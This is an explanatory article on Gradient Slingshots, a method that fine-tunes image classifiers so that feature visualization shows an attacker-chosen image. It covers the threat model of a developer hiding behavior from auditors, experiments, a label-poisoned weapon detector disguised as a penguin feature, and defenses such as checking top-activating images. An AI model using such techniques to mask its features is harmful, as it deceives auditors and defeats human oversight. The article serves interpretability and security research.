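# Gradient Slingshots, a method for falsifying feature visualizations

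## Feature visualization and the question the paper asks

Gradient Slingshots is a method for altering an image-recognition network so that feature visualization, a common technique for inspecting such networks, gives a false picture of what one part of the network does. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues introduced it in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024). The method uses further training, or fine-tuning, to change the numbers stored in the network but not its layers or their connections. The altered network behaves almost as before on ordinary photographs, but a person who inspects that part with feature visualization sees an image that someone else chose in advance.

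### Features and the images that activate them

An image classifier passes an image's pixel values through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations, from the output of earlier layers. The last layer has one number for each class, such as "cat" or "wolf spider". Training adjusts the parameters of these computations, called weights, until the last layer gives the right answers. Nobody chooses what the activations in the middle layers represent, so people have to work that out after training.

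Researchers use feature visualization to study a feature, which is either a single neuron or a direction in a layer's activations (a weighted combination of neurons). Either kind of feature assigns one number to any image. Researchers study directions as well as neurons because a single neuron does not always match a single concept. For example, *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows a neuron with high values for two types of animal faces and for car bodies.

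Activation maximization means finding the inputs that make a feature's value as high as possible. The term comes from Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, who thought that such an input could be "a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". The simplest way to find one is to run a dataset through the network and keep the top-activating images, the real images with the highest values. Erhan and colleagues noted that they had no rule for how many images to keep or how to combine them, and that they could not tell from a high value which part of an image caused it. If every top image for a neuron shows a dog on a lawn, the neuron may detect dogs, fur or grass.

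So they dropped the restriction to existing images and treated the search as an optimization problem over all possible inputs (of a fixed overall magnitude, in their version). Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write it without that constraint. With *f* for the feature and *x* for the image, the task is to find

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x} f(x).$$

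No formula gives the answer, because *f* can have a great many peaks. The usual approach is gradient ascent. It starts from an image of random noise and computes the gradient of *f*, which gives, for every pixel, how much *f* would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Then it moves the whole image a small step in that direction and repeats:

$$x^{(i+1)} = x^{(i)} + \epsilon \, \nabla f\big(x^{(i)}\big).$$

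Here *i* is the step number and ε is the step size. The weights stay fixed and only the image changes. Feature visualization is activation maximization that synthesizes an image through this optimization.

Gradient ascent climbs to a peak near its route, which may not be the highest. Erhan and colleagues tested how much this matters by running it from nine random starts for each unit, in small networks trained on handwritten digits and on tiny patches of natural images. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. This agreement is reassuring but limited, because all nine starts were the same kind of noise. It shows that starting in one region of image space leads to one result, but not what starting elsewhere would produce.

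According to Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, the main reason to synthesize an image when real ones are available is that optimization separates what causes a feature to activate from what merely accompanies the cause. In the example above, a synthesized image of fur with no grass in it would show that the feature responds to fur rather than grass. However, optimization usually yields one extreme example, while a dataset offers a range of examples.

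### Fourier space and transformation robustness

Plain gradient ascent on pixels does not work well on modern networks. According to Olah and colleagues, it typically produces an image full of noise and meaningless fine-grained patterns that nonetheless activates the feature very strongly. They relate these patterns to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, carefully computed changes that make a network misclassify them. Layers that reduce the image's resolution seem to be part of the cause, since they leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Two remedies have become common.

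One way to reduce noise in a feature visualization is to optimize the image in Fourier space. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad shifts of light and dark to very fine stripes, and the optimization adjusts the strength of each wave instead of the brightness of each pixel. Neighboring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, while the wave strengths are close to independent. Rescaling the waves so that all frequencies have equal energy, and making a similar correction for colors, leaves much less fine-grained noise in the direction of steepest ascent.

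The other remedy is transformation robustness, in which the program randomly shifts, rotates or scales the image slightly before each step. Recognizable shapes still work after these changes, but noise patterns that depend on one exact position do not. For most of the images in their article, Olah and colleagues used both remedies over 2,560 steps, shifting the image by up to 16 pixels, rotating it by up to five degrees and changing its scale by up to five percent.

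Moving to Fourier space doesn't change where the peaks of *f* are but, as Olah and colleagues explain, it can change which peak the optimization reaches. A feature visualization therefore depends on both the feature and the optimization procedure, particularly the gradients along the optimization path. Gradient Slingshots exploits the dependence on the procedure.

### What auditors use the images for

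An auditor, who examines a network on behalf of a regulator, a customer or the developer, can use these images to label features. The auditor synthesizes an image for a feature, recognizes something in it, such as a striped texture or a weapon, and records that as what the feature detects. Bareeva and colleagues cite work in which researchers used activation maximization to find neurons that contribute to undesirable behavior, and work on detecting backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden rule that somebody has trained into a network, such as assigning a certain class to any picture that contains a certain sticker. Ordinary accuracy tests miss it because ordinary test images lack the sticker. Synthesis does not depend on a test set, so in principle it can reveal what triggers the backdoor.

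Some authors have gone further and proposed making feature visualization a regular part of testing AI applications. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) took such proposals as one reason to ask whether a dishonest developer could defeat the technique.

The optimization starts from noise, and neither the noise nor the half-formed images that follow look like photographs. Users never submit such inputs, and accuracy tests do not include them. Standard visualization libraries draw the starting point from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. In the Fourier setup that Bareeva and colleagues use, a starting point of exactly zero corresponds to a uniform mid-gray picture. Changing the feature's values near this starting point can alter the visualization completely without harming the network's performance on real photographs.

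### Earlier attacks that change the network's structure

In 2023, Geirhos and colleagues were the first to show that one can falsify feature visualizations at will. They call a visualization method unreliable if one can change a unit's visualization without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data, and they built two kinds of network for which feature visualization is unreliable in this sense.

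Geirhos and colleagues call their first method a fooling circuit. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images that arise during visualization. For a photograph, the circuit passes on the value of the original unit, and for a synthetic image it passes on the value of a second unit, whose visualization then appears in place of the true one. The second unit can be an existing one or a new filter with an arbitrary picture written into it (they used the Mona Lisa). The added classifier was right 99.49 percent of the time. Falsifying every visualization in the last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier, reduced the model's accuracy on the ImageNet photo collection only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

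Their second construction needs no classifier. Visualizations usually drive a unit to much higher values than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues therefore replaced a block in another standard network, ResNet-50, with one containing extra units that stay inactive at the values photographs produce and dominate at higher values. All 512 units of the layer then gave nearly the same visualization, and accuracy did not change.

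Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether visualizations can be trusted when no one has tampered with the network. They devised a sanity check: if a visualization of "cat" explains how a network processes cats, it should activate roughly the same units, layer by layer, as photographs of cats do. They applied this check to the class units of an unmanipulated Inception-V1. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for photographs of a class were about as different from the activations for its visualization as from those for photographs of other classes. The similarity rose only in the last third. So this network already had, to some degree, the separation between photographs and synthetic images that the fooling circuit enforces.

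They also proved a theorem about what a visualization can guarantee. Suppose someone knows exactly where a function has its highest and lowest points and what its values are there, which is more than feature visualization provides in practice. Guessing the midpoint between the two values for every other input keeps the error to at most half the range. The theorem shows that no rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for any rule and any function, there is another function with the same highest and lowest points on which the rule is off by at least half the range. This holds for neural networks in general, except for very simple functions such as constants.

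This worst-case result shows that a deceptive function exists, but not whether anyone could reach it by training a particular network. Geirhos and colleagues built theirs by adding or replacing network parts.

An auditor could notice the parts that a fooling circuit adds to a model. Feature visualization requires gradients, so an auditor who uses it generally already has the model's weights and code. Bareeva and colleagues argue that this access makes structural changes easy to detect, especially in a standard architecture such as Inception-V1 or ResNet-50, whose layers anyone can compare with the published design. An extra classifier wired to the input or a filter as large as the whole image would stand out. They grant that a fooling circuit should reproduce a chosen image more exactly than their own method does, because it has a unit dedicated to storing that image. They set out to determine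 whether a standard architecture with nothing added could deceive an auditor in the same way, which was unclear before their work.

### Versions of the paper

Bareeva and colleagues posted their first version in January 2024, with experiments on small convolutional networks for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and 32-by-32-pixel color pictures (CIFAR-10). That year they also presented the work at two workshops at the machine learning conference ICML, one on AI safety and one on mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what networks compute. A much enlarged revision followed in June 2025, with Sebastian Lapuschkin as an added author. It covers larger networks, including vision transformers, which differ in design from convolutional networks, and compares the method with ProxPulse, another fine-tuning attack that a different group published in 2024. Bareeva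 and colleagues (2025) published the paper in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, and the final revision dates from January 2026.

### The threat model

The attacker controls the model before the audit and can fine-tune it. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a startup that wants to hide some aspect of its model's behavior from a regulator. The attacker picks a feature whose function they want to hide, and a target image for its visualization to show. The feature must keep performing that function, because the attacker wants to disguise the model without breaking it.

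The attacker does not need the original training data, though it helps. Bareeva and colleagues did not have it for one model, OpenAI's CLIP, so they used a small sample of ImageNet and pictures from Wikimedia Commons to keep the model's behavior stable. The attacker could therefore also be someone who downloads a public model, alters it and passes it on.

The attacker needs to know how the auditor will run the visualization, especially where the optimization starts. Knowing the center of the region where the starting image will fall is enough, because the fine-tuning reshapes the feature's values throughout that region and along the way to the target. The center is easy to predict if auditors use the standard libraries, which start from zero-mean noise. The attacker also needs to know whether the auditor optimizes pixels or Fourier coefficients, because Bareeva and colleagues carry out the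 manipulation in the same space as the optimization. The theory behind the attack assumes that the attacker knows the optimization algorithm too.

The auditor receives a network with a standard architecture and close to normal accuracy. The visualization runs without error and produces an image the attacker chose, and repeating it with fresh noise from the same distribution gives much the same result. An auditor who also had the original weights could compare the two sets and see the change, so the danger is greatest where only the altered model is available. The auditor can also look at top-activating images or depart from the default settings. The attacker has to guess which settings the auditor will use, and cannot adjust the model once the auditor has it.

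## What the experiments on image classifiers found

Bareeva and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers ranging from a six-layer network for handwritten digits to a large vision transformer for ImageNet photographs. In each network, they chose one output neuron, such as the one for "cat", and fine-tuned the network to make that neuron's visualization show an unrelated target image.

### How the authors measured success

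Test accuracy shows whether the network as a whole still works. For the manipulated neuron, the experiments measured the AUROC, which describes how well the neuron's value separates images of its class from other images. The AUROC of a "cat" neuron is the probability that its value is higher for a random photo of a cat than for a random photo of something else. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance. Only the order of the values matters, so a neuron can keep a perfect AUROC even if all its values drop so far that the network stops answering "cat".

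Two measures compare the visualization with the target image. LPIPS, a perceptual distance, compares the activations the two images produce in another network (here AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier). A lower value means the images look more alike. CLIP similarity uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that maps images and texts into a common space, with pictures near their captions. The similarity is higher when the two images are closer together in that space.

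CLIP can also compare an image with a text, which gives a score called label alignment. The experiments measure it for a description of the target ("an image of a dalmatian") and for a description of what the neuron really detects ("an image of a wolf spider"). These scores are low even for good matches. In an unaltered ResNet-50, the visualization of the "wolf spider" neuron scores 0.29 with its own label and 0.23 with the Dalmatian label, a difference of 0.06 between the right description and a wrong one.

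Each classifier's scores are averages over 100 visualizations of its neuron, each started from fresh random noise. The scores usually vary by only 0.01 to 0.03 between visualizations, so the outcome hardly depends on the noise. This spread does not measure how much the outcome would change if the fine-tuning were repeated.

### Five classifiers before and after the attack

The fine-tuning normally has two goals: to make the neuron's gradients point toward the target image, and to keep activations on real images as they were. Alpha, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on preserving those activations, and the manipulation gets the rest. The table shows five networks before and after fine-tuning, each with its chosen value of alpha.

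| Network and image size | Neuron and target image | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | CLIP similarity to target | LPIPS distance to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network, MNIST digits, 28 pixels | "zero", a cross | 99.67 → 98.98 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.88 → 0.93 | 0.15 → 0.11 |
| VGG-9, CIFAR-10, 32 pixels | "cat", the word "FAKE" | 86.33 → 85.15 | 0.97 → 0.96 | 0.74 → 0.78 | 0.25 → 0.16 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet, 64 pixels | "gondola", a combine harvester | 71.89 → 71.40 | 0.99 → 0.97 | 0.64 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.34 |
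| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 224 pixels | "wolf spider", a Dalmatian | 76.13 → 75.13 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.53 → 0.69 | 0.69 → 0.59 |
| ViT-L/32, ImageNet, 224 pixels | "broccoli", sea lions on rocks | 76.97 → 76.06 | 1.00 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.50 | 0.73 → 0.74 |

Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.2 points, and every neuron remained a good detector of its class. The similarity scores can only be compared within a row. The unaltered digit network already scores 0.88, presumably because CLIP assigns high similarity to any two tiny black-and-white drawings.

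The results vary with network size on a stricter measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images region by region and equals 1 if they are identical. SSIM rose from 0.04 to 0.75 for the cross and from 0.03 to 0.33 for the word "FAKE", so the small networks reproduced the target image itself, the digit network very closely. For ResNet-50, SSIM stayed at about 0.05. Its visualization shares the target's subject and some of its look, but the shapes are in different places.

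The visualizations of the two small networks used gradient ascent without random transformations. For the three larger networks, the researchers added transformation robustness and used Adam, a more elaborate optimizer. They rotated the image by up to 20 degrees at each step, whereas Olah and colleagues had used five, so the attack works even against a fairly strong version of this remedy. But they chose the transformations after trying several recipes, and an auditor might choose others.

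### The wolf spider neuron and the choice of alpha

ResNet-50 is the most informative case because it is a standard network with public weights and the paper covers it in the most detail. The target image was a photograph of a Dalmatian holding a tennis ball. At an alpha of 0.64, the visualization's alignment with the Dalmatian label rose from 0.23 to 0.31, and its alignment with the wolf spider label fell from 0.29 to 0.23. The two labels roughly swapped scores, so CLIP matches the manipulated visualization with "wolf spider" no better than it matched the original with "dalmatian".

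The neuron still responds to wolf spiders, with an AUROC of 1.00. That figure is rounded, however, and only 50 of the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet test set show wolf spiders. An AUROC of 0.995 would also round to 1.00, and at that value about 250 other photographs would outrank a wolf spider on average. So the figure shows that the neuron's function survived in general, but not that the ranking at the very top stayed the same.

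The authors repeated the fine-tuning with many values of alpha. A selection shows the pattern:

| Alpha | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | CLIP similarity to target | LPIPS distance to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered network | 76.13 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 76.07 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 75.77 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 0.64 | 75.13 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 0.50 | 71.52 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
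| 0.30 | 52.09 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.20 | 21.97 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

At high values of the weighting parameter, the attack fails because training puts almost all the weight on keeping the network unchanged, and the visualization still shows a wolf spider. The visualization changes abruptly at a value somewhere between 0.70 and 0.64.

Low values fail too, which is surprising because an attacker who cares little about accuracy should be able to get a better Dalmatian. At 0.05, the network is close to guessing, and its visualization resembles the target no more than the original did. Bareeva and colleagues offer two hypotheses, which they did not test separately. Drastic changes to the feature's values may create new peaks far from the target, where the optimization gets stuck. The network may also need its existing features to store the target. It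 can learn to make the "wolf spider" neuron respond to a combination of spotted fur, eyes and the green of a tennis ball, but only if it still recognizes them.

The digit network behaved differently. Its visualization matched the cross more closely at an alpha of 0.001 than at 0.8, although its accuracy had fallen to 19 percent and the neuron had almost stopped detecting zeros. A network this small can apparently store a simple image without help from its other features. The results also varied erratically with alpha. The cross came out well at 0.7 and 0.01, but at 0.5 the visualization was further from the target than the unaltered network's (an LPIPS of 0.29 against 0.15). An attacker therefore has to search for a good value of alpha, which the paper lists among the method's limitations. One fine-tuning run on ResNet-50 took about three hours on a single graphics processor.

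### Other neurons in the same network

To show that they had not picked an unusually easy neuron, Bareeva and colleagues also attacked the first ten output neurons of ResNet-50, using the same Dalmatian target. Seven of these neurons detect kinds of fish, sharks or rays, and the other three detect the rooster, the hen and the ostrich. All ten attacks worked about as well as the one on the wolf spider neuron. CLIP similarity to the target rose from 0.49–0.57 to 0.65–0.72, and every visualization was closer to the Dalmatian label than to the neuron's own label after the attack. Accuracy typically fell by half a point to one point, and no AUROC fell by more than 0.01.

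This makes it unlikely that the wolf spider was a lucky choice. But the evidence is limited because all the classifier experiments target output neurons, and the class names already show what those neurons are supposed to detect. Auditors need feature visualization more for the unlabeled features in the middle of a network. The only hidden feature attacked is in the weapon detector, which the next section covers.

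Bareeva and colleagues also checked whether the attack on the wolf spider neuron had changed the visualizations of neurons it did not target. For the same ten neurons, they compared a reference visualization with 100 visualizations from the original network and 100 from the altered one. For nine of the ten, the average CLIP similarity differed by at most 0.03 between the two networks. For the "hammerhead" neuron, it dropped from 0.95 to 0.82 and began to vary a good deal from run to run. They conclude that the attack leaves other features unaffected, which is a little too strong given the hammerhead result. Ten neurons out of 999 is also a small sample, and it includes no spiders or dogs, the first classes to check for side effects.

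### Why larger images are harder to reproduce

Bareeva and colleagues explain the difference between small and large networks by how much of an image a network can memorize. For the optimization to arrive at one particular picture, the network must distinguish it from all others. Convolutional networks are poorly suited to this because their filters cover small patches, each filter detects one pattern and discards the rest, and pooling layers then discard much of the information about position. Geirhos and colleagues avoided the problem by adding a filter as large as the whole image, which an unmodified architecture does not have. If this explanation is right, a network should reproduce the target better if it has more filters and they are larger relative to the image. A five-pixel filter covers a much larger share of a 28-pixel digit than of a 224-pixel photograph.

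The five networks in the first table fit this idea, but they also differ in design, training data and target, so they can't establish it. A more controlled experiment used 16 versions of VGG, an older family of convolutional networks, all trained on CIFAR-10. They had four depths, from 11 to 19 layers, and four widths (the number of filters per layer). In each network, the method turned the visualization of the "cat" neuron into a photograph of a goldfish.

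Wider networks lost much less accuracy. Accuracy fell by 30 to 51 points in the four narrowest networks, 10 to 38 at the next width, 4 to 10 at the one after that, and 2 to 5 in the four widest. The goldfish was also more exact in wider networks, with an LPIPS distance of 0.08 to 0.17 in the narrowest and 0.02 to 0.04 in the widest. By this measure, even the narrow networks produced a recognizable fish. Extra width seems to let a network produce the image without losing much of its ability to classify.

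Depth had a less consistent effect. The deepest network did not always produce the best fish image. The paper tentatively attributes this to "shattered gradients", a known problem in which the gradients of very deep networks resemble random noise and make training harder. All 16 networks seem to have had the same training settings, so some of the damage to the narrow ones may come from unsuitable settings.

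The paper describes a second way to memorize an image, which needs less capacity. Networks give similar internal activations to similar pictures, so fine-tuning can tie the neuron to the activations those pictures share instead of storing every detail of the target. This amounts to teaching the neuron a very narrow concept, and the optimization then produces some image that fits it. This would explain why visualizations from the large transformers show the target's subject and general arrangement but not the target itself. For example, the target photo for the weapon detector shows a penguin, and the visualization shows a different penguin of the same species in a similar pose.

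### Which targets work

Bareeva and colleagues tested whether some target images are easier to plant than others, as they should be if networks build the target out of features they already have. They changed only the target image for the "gondola" neuron of ResNet-18. Photographs worked best, with no clear difference between those in the training data and those outside it. A plain pink image and a sketch of a dog, both unlike anything in the training data, worked less well.

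A plain gray target also gave poor results, but for a different reason. The optimization starts from the same gray, so there is no path to reshape, and the fine-tuning covers only a small region around that point. Random shifts and rotations easily push the image out of that region.

The best result came from a photo of a bird on water whose outline resembles a gondola. The paper takes this as a sign that a target is easier to plant if it has something in common with what the neuron already detects. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the results and rests on one image. Many of the other visualizations, including several with photographs as targets, contained the fine repetitive patterns that often appear in feature visualizations even without manipulation.

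### Can the attacker choose any image?

Bareeva and colleagues conclude that feature visualization can be made to display "arbitrary images". This is close to true for small networks and for the wide VGG networks. For ResNet-50, the visualization can be made to show a chosen subject but not an exact picture, and the transformer ViT-L/32 is harder still to manipulate.

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another, while a convolutional network slides small filters over the image. The attack on the vision transformer used a variant of the training objective that works on the feature's values instead of its gradients. This variant took about a minute to run but was less effective on convolutional networks. The aim was to make the visualization of the "broccoli" neuron look like a photo of sea lions on beige rocks. The visualization came no closer to that photo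 (CLIP similarity went from 0.51 to 0.50 and LPIPS from 0.73 to 0.74). However, its alignment with the text "an abstract picture of sea lions on beige rocks" rose from 0.23 to 0.29, and its alignment with the corresponding text about broccoli fell from 0.28 to 0.25. An auditor would probably not see the target photo, but would have more reason to think of sea lions and less reason to think of broccoli.

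That may be enough for an attacker who wants to hide what a feature does, but the method would be much weaker for planting one specific picture. Part of the discrepancy may come from the measures, since CLIP can match a visualization full of saturated colors and repeated shapes to sea lions even when it looks nothing like a photograph. In ResNet-18 the pattern was reversed. The visualization came much closer to the combine harvester photo, but its alignment with the gondola label barely fell, from 0.25 to 0.24. The experiments did not test what people saw in any of these images, so how often a human auditor would be misled is unknown.

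The manipulation also worked against MACO, a newer visualization method popular for transformers, although the altered transformer had not been retrained for it. MACO also works in Fourier space, but it fixes the strength of each wave and lets the optimization change only how the waves line up. Its images again matched the sea lion label better than the broccoli label, so an auditor who switched to MACO would still have been misled. The images looked like tiled versions of the earlier visualizations, because MACO's recommended settings zoom in on 20 to 25 percent of the image at every step. However, the test covers only one neuron in one network, and MACO is closely related to the method that the attack was built for.

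### Comparison with ProxPulse

Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) introduced ProxPulse in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*. The method raises the lowest activations in a small region around a target image, so that the whole region activates the feature strongly. A second training term keeps the network's final outputs close to the original ones. ProxPulse does not connect the region to the point where gradient ascent starts, so gradient ascent is not guaranteed to find it.

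Bareeva and colleagues ran ProxPulse on their own test case, which tries to make the visualization of a wolf spider neuron show a Dalmatian. They used the settings from the original ProxPulse paper and also tried a much smaller weight for the term that changes the visualization. Accuracy fell from 76.13 percent to 69.03 percent with the smaller weight and 58.51 percent with the original weight, compared with 75.13 percent for Gradient Slingshots. Neither weight brought the visualization noticeably closer to a Dalmatian, with CLIP similarity to the target at 0.53 and 0.54, about the same as in the unaltered network, while Gradient Slingshots reached 0.69. With the smaller weight, ProxPulse partly hid the spider, lowering the alignment with the wolf spider label from 0.29 to 0.24, almost as far as Gradient Slingshots did.

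These numbers are very different from those of Nanfack and colleagues, who report accuracy losses below one percentage point on several ImageNet networks, including a ResNet-50. But Nanfack and colleagues changed all the channels of a hidden layer at once, and they mainly measured whether the channels' visualizations had become similar to one another, rather than how closely they matched a target. They also used two target images, because with only one, some of the visualizations hardly changed. The comparison by Bareeva and colleagues involves a single output neuron and a single target, and they searched for a good alpha much more thoroughly for their own method than for the one by Nanfack and colleagues. It shows that Gradient Slingshots is better at making one neuron's visualization show a chosen subject, which is what it was designed for.

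The two attacks also differ in how they affect which real photographs activate a feature most strongly. Nanfack and colleagues set out to change these top-activating images along with the visualization, and succeeded. In some layers, including the one they attacked in ResNet-50, the ranking of photographs by how strongly they activate a channel changed so much that the channel's function had probably changed too. Gradient Slingshots is designed to preserve the feature's original function, so an auditor can still use real images to find out what the feature detects.

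## A simulated audit and the proposed defenses

Bareeva and colleagues also ran a case study in which they built a weapon detector with a deliberate flaw, then used Gradient Slingshots to disguise the internal feature that would have revealed the flaw.

### A detector that calls assault rifles harmless

The detector uses the image encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer, and a small network on top that classifies the encoder's output as weapon or non-weapon. At first, the researchers left the encoder unchanged and trained only the small network. They used a public collection of weapon photographs, 5,000 ImageNet photographs from classes without weapons, and 200 pictures of assault rifles from Wikimedia Commons. They deliberately labeled every assault rifle "non-weapon", a technique known as label poisoning. The trained detector classified all the assault rifles in the test as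 non-weapons and still recognized 99.3 percent of other weapons.

CLIP has no output neuron for assault rifles, so the researchers had to construct a feature. They picked 27 pictures that show an assault rifle clearly, averaged the encoder's activations for them at layer 22, and subtracted the average for 500 random ImageNet photographs. The result is a direction **v** that leads from ordinary pictures toward rifles. If *g(x)* stands for the activations of layer 22 on an image *x*, the feature is

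$$f(x) = \mathbf{v} \cdot g(x).$$

Then they fine-tuned the model so that this feature's visualization would show a photograph of a gentoo penguin. The fine-tuning took about five minutes on one graphics processor. To preserve the feature's ordinary behavior, they used less than one percent of ImageNet and 200 pictures each of assault rifles and gentoo penguins.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
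| Assault rifles classified as harmless | 100% | 100% |
| Other weapons recognized | 99.3% | about 98% |
| AUROC of the feature for assault rifles | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AUROC of the feature for gentoo penguins | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| CLIP similarity of the visualization to the target | 0.60 | 0.88 |

No other large network in the paper came this close to its target. The similarity score calls for some caution because it comes from a smaller OpenAI CLIP model, which is related to the manipulated network and may rate its images as more penguin-like than a person would. However, the example shown in the paper is recognizably a penguin.

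The AUROC of 0.62 for penguins shows that the change slightly affected responses to real photographs, but a penguin detector would score much higher.

It is less clear how much the manipulation affected the rest of the encoder. In this experiment, the training term that preserves behavior covered only the values of the rifle feature, not the other directions in layer 22. The small loss on other weapons suggests that the layer still works for this task, but it is little evidence about other tasks. Bareeva and colleagues say the effect on internal representations needs further analysis.

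### The imagined auditor

The paper describes an auditor who works in three steps. First, they split the model's internal activations into features, for instance with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Next, they synthesize an image for each feature and label the feature from that image alone. Finally, they use an attribution method to find which features led the model to its answer. The paper's example is layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output score and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn.

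In the original detector, this procedure should expose the poisoned labels, because the auditor would find a feature that looks like an assault rifle but pushes the answer strongly toward "non-weapon". In the altered detector, the feature pushes just as strongly, but it is labeled "penguin", and a penguin is a legitimate reason to classify a picture as "non-weapon".

Nobody carried out this audit. The study had no human participants, and the researchers do not report running a sparse autoencoder or an attribution method on the detector. They visualized the exact direction they had manipulated. A sparse autoencoder trained on the altered model might find a slightly different direction for rifles, or several, and the experiment does not show what visualizations of those directions would look like.

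Bareeva and colleagues write that the attack makes the discovery "effectively impossible". That is true at most for an auditor who interprets features only through visualizations. Anyone who gave the detector a few photographs of assault rifles would find the flaw at once. Even within the three steps, an auditor who traced the verdict on a rifle photograph might wonder why a penguin feature was so active. The attack is more dangerous when it hides flaws that an auditor would not think to test for, such as a backdoor with an unknown trigger, but the case study does not include one.

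### Clipping, transformations and Adam

The first version of the paper, from January 2024, tested four defenses on the small networks for digits and CIFAR-10 pictures. Three of them change how the auditor runs the optimization:

- Gradient clipping shortens any gradient whose length exceeds a limit, here 1.
- Transformation robustness, in this test, meant padding the image, rotating it by up to 20 degrees, rescaling it and cropping it back to size.
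- The Adam optimizer replaced plain gradient ascent, with a step size ten times smaller.

The fourth was to look at top-activating images.

In 2024, Bareeva and colleagues described the attack in theory as a single leap, which explains why a change in step size might have helped the auditor. The attacker gives the feature steep gradients in the slingshot zone, the region where the optimization starts, so that one step throws the image into the landing zone, the region around the target. How far the image flies depends on the step size. If the attacker expects a step size somewhere between *a* and *b*, the landing zone must be large enough to catch the image in every case. With the best choice of gradient strength, its radius has to satisfy

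$$R_L \ge \frac{b-a}{b+a}\,\big(d + R_B\big),$$

where *d* is the distance from the center of the slingshot zone to the target and *R_B* is the radius of the slingshot zone. (An extra term appears if the trained gradients are inexact.) An attacker who knows the step size exactly can make do with a tiny landing zone. One who has to allow for anything from 0.01 to 0.1 needs a radius of at least 82 percent of *d + R_B*, so the landing zone would cover most of the way back to the start. An auditor who clips the gradient also shortens the leap, and the image may come down in territory that the attacker never reshaped.

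The final version closes this gap with a tunnel, a reshaped region that contains every straight line from the slingshot zone to the landing zone. Everywhere in the tunnel the gradient leads toward the target, with a strength γ times the remaining distance. With step size ε, the distance to the target after each step is

$$d^{(i+1)} = (1 - \epsilon\gamma)\, d^{(i)},$$

which shrinks to zero for any step size below 1/γ. A smaller step only makes the journey longer. Clipping doesn't help either, since it shortens the steps without turning them. Adam and random transformations do change the direction of travel, and this calculation covers neither, so for those the evidence has to come from experiments.

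By 2025 the attack was tested against a visualization procedure that included all three measures, with clipping for every network and the other two for the larger ones. The penguin still appeared in the weapon detector's visualization despite fairly harsh transformations. At each of 3,000 steps, the program rotated the image twice, added random noise and zoomed in on a crop covering between half and three quarters of the picture.

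So an auditor gains little from using these measures, although the attack's robustness to other regularization strategies needs rigorous validation, according to the paper's list of limitations.

### Top-activating images

The remaining defense is to look at the real photographs that most activate a feature. In a 2020 workshop paper, Borowski and colleagues had already argued that natural images are more informative than synthetic visualizations for interpreting what activates a convolutional network. Gradient Slingshots adds a security reason to use them. The attacker wants to preserve the feature's function, so the photographs that activated it most before the attack should still do so afterward. If they don't, the feature has probably lost the function the attacker wanted to hide.

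Bareeva and colleagues checked this for the rifle feature and for the "wolf spider" neuron of ResNet-50, whose visualization they had turned into a Dalmatian. They ranked the ImageNet test photographs by how strongly each one activated the feature, before and after the attack. For the rifle feature, they added 40 pictures each of assault rifles and gentoo penguins. For both features, the top nine photographs mostly showed the true subject both before and after the attack.

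They also compared the top 100 using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of images that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The Jaccard similarity of two lists is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they share nothing. It was 0.84 for the rifle feature and 0.56 for the wolf spider neuron. Two lists of 100 that share *k* images have a similarity of *k*/(200 − *k*), so about 91 of the 100 photographs stayed on the list for rifles and about 72 for wolf spiders.

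The lower figure is less bad than it looks, because the test set has only 50 wolf spiders and at least half of any top 100 must therefore come from other classes. Those images are near misses, and a small change in the feature's values can easily reorder them.

However, a Dalmatian now ranks first for the wolf spider neuron. It is the only Dalmatian in the top 100, but an auditor who looked only at the top photograph would think it confirmed the false visualization. No penguin reached the top 100 for the rifle feature. In examples from other networks, the attack sometimes changed the top nine photographs substantially. The paper recommends sampling more broadly from the top of the ranking, which "often recovers the original concept". An auditor should therefore look at dozens of images, though even this may not always work.

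### Using the check in a real audit

The Jaccard figures, which compare the altered model with the original, are evidence that top-activating images stay informative after the attack. An auditor without the original model can't compute these figures, and an auditor with both models can compare their weights directly.

The auditor can compare a feature's visualization with its top-activating images in the same model. The mismatch is obvious when the visualization shows a penguin and the images show assault rifles. However, the paper gives no threshold for how large a mismatch should count as suspicious, and it does not measure how often the comparison would raise a false alarm on unmanipulated networks. Mismatches do occur in those networks, for example when a neuron responds to several unrelated things and its visualization shows only one of them. Measuring the false alarm rate would require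 making the same comparison for many features in unmanipulated networks.

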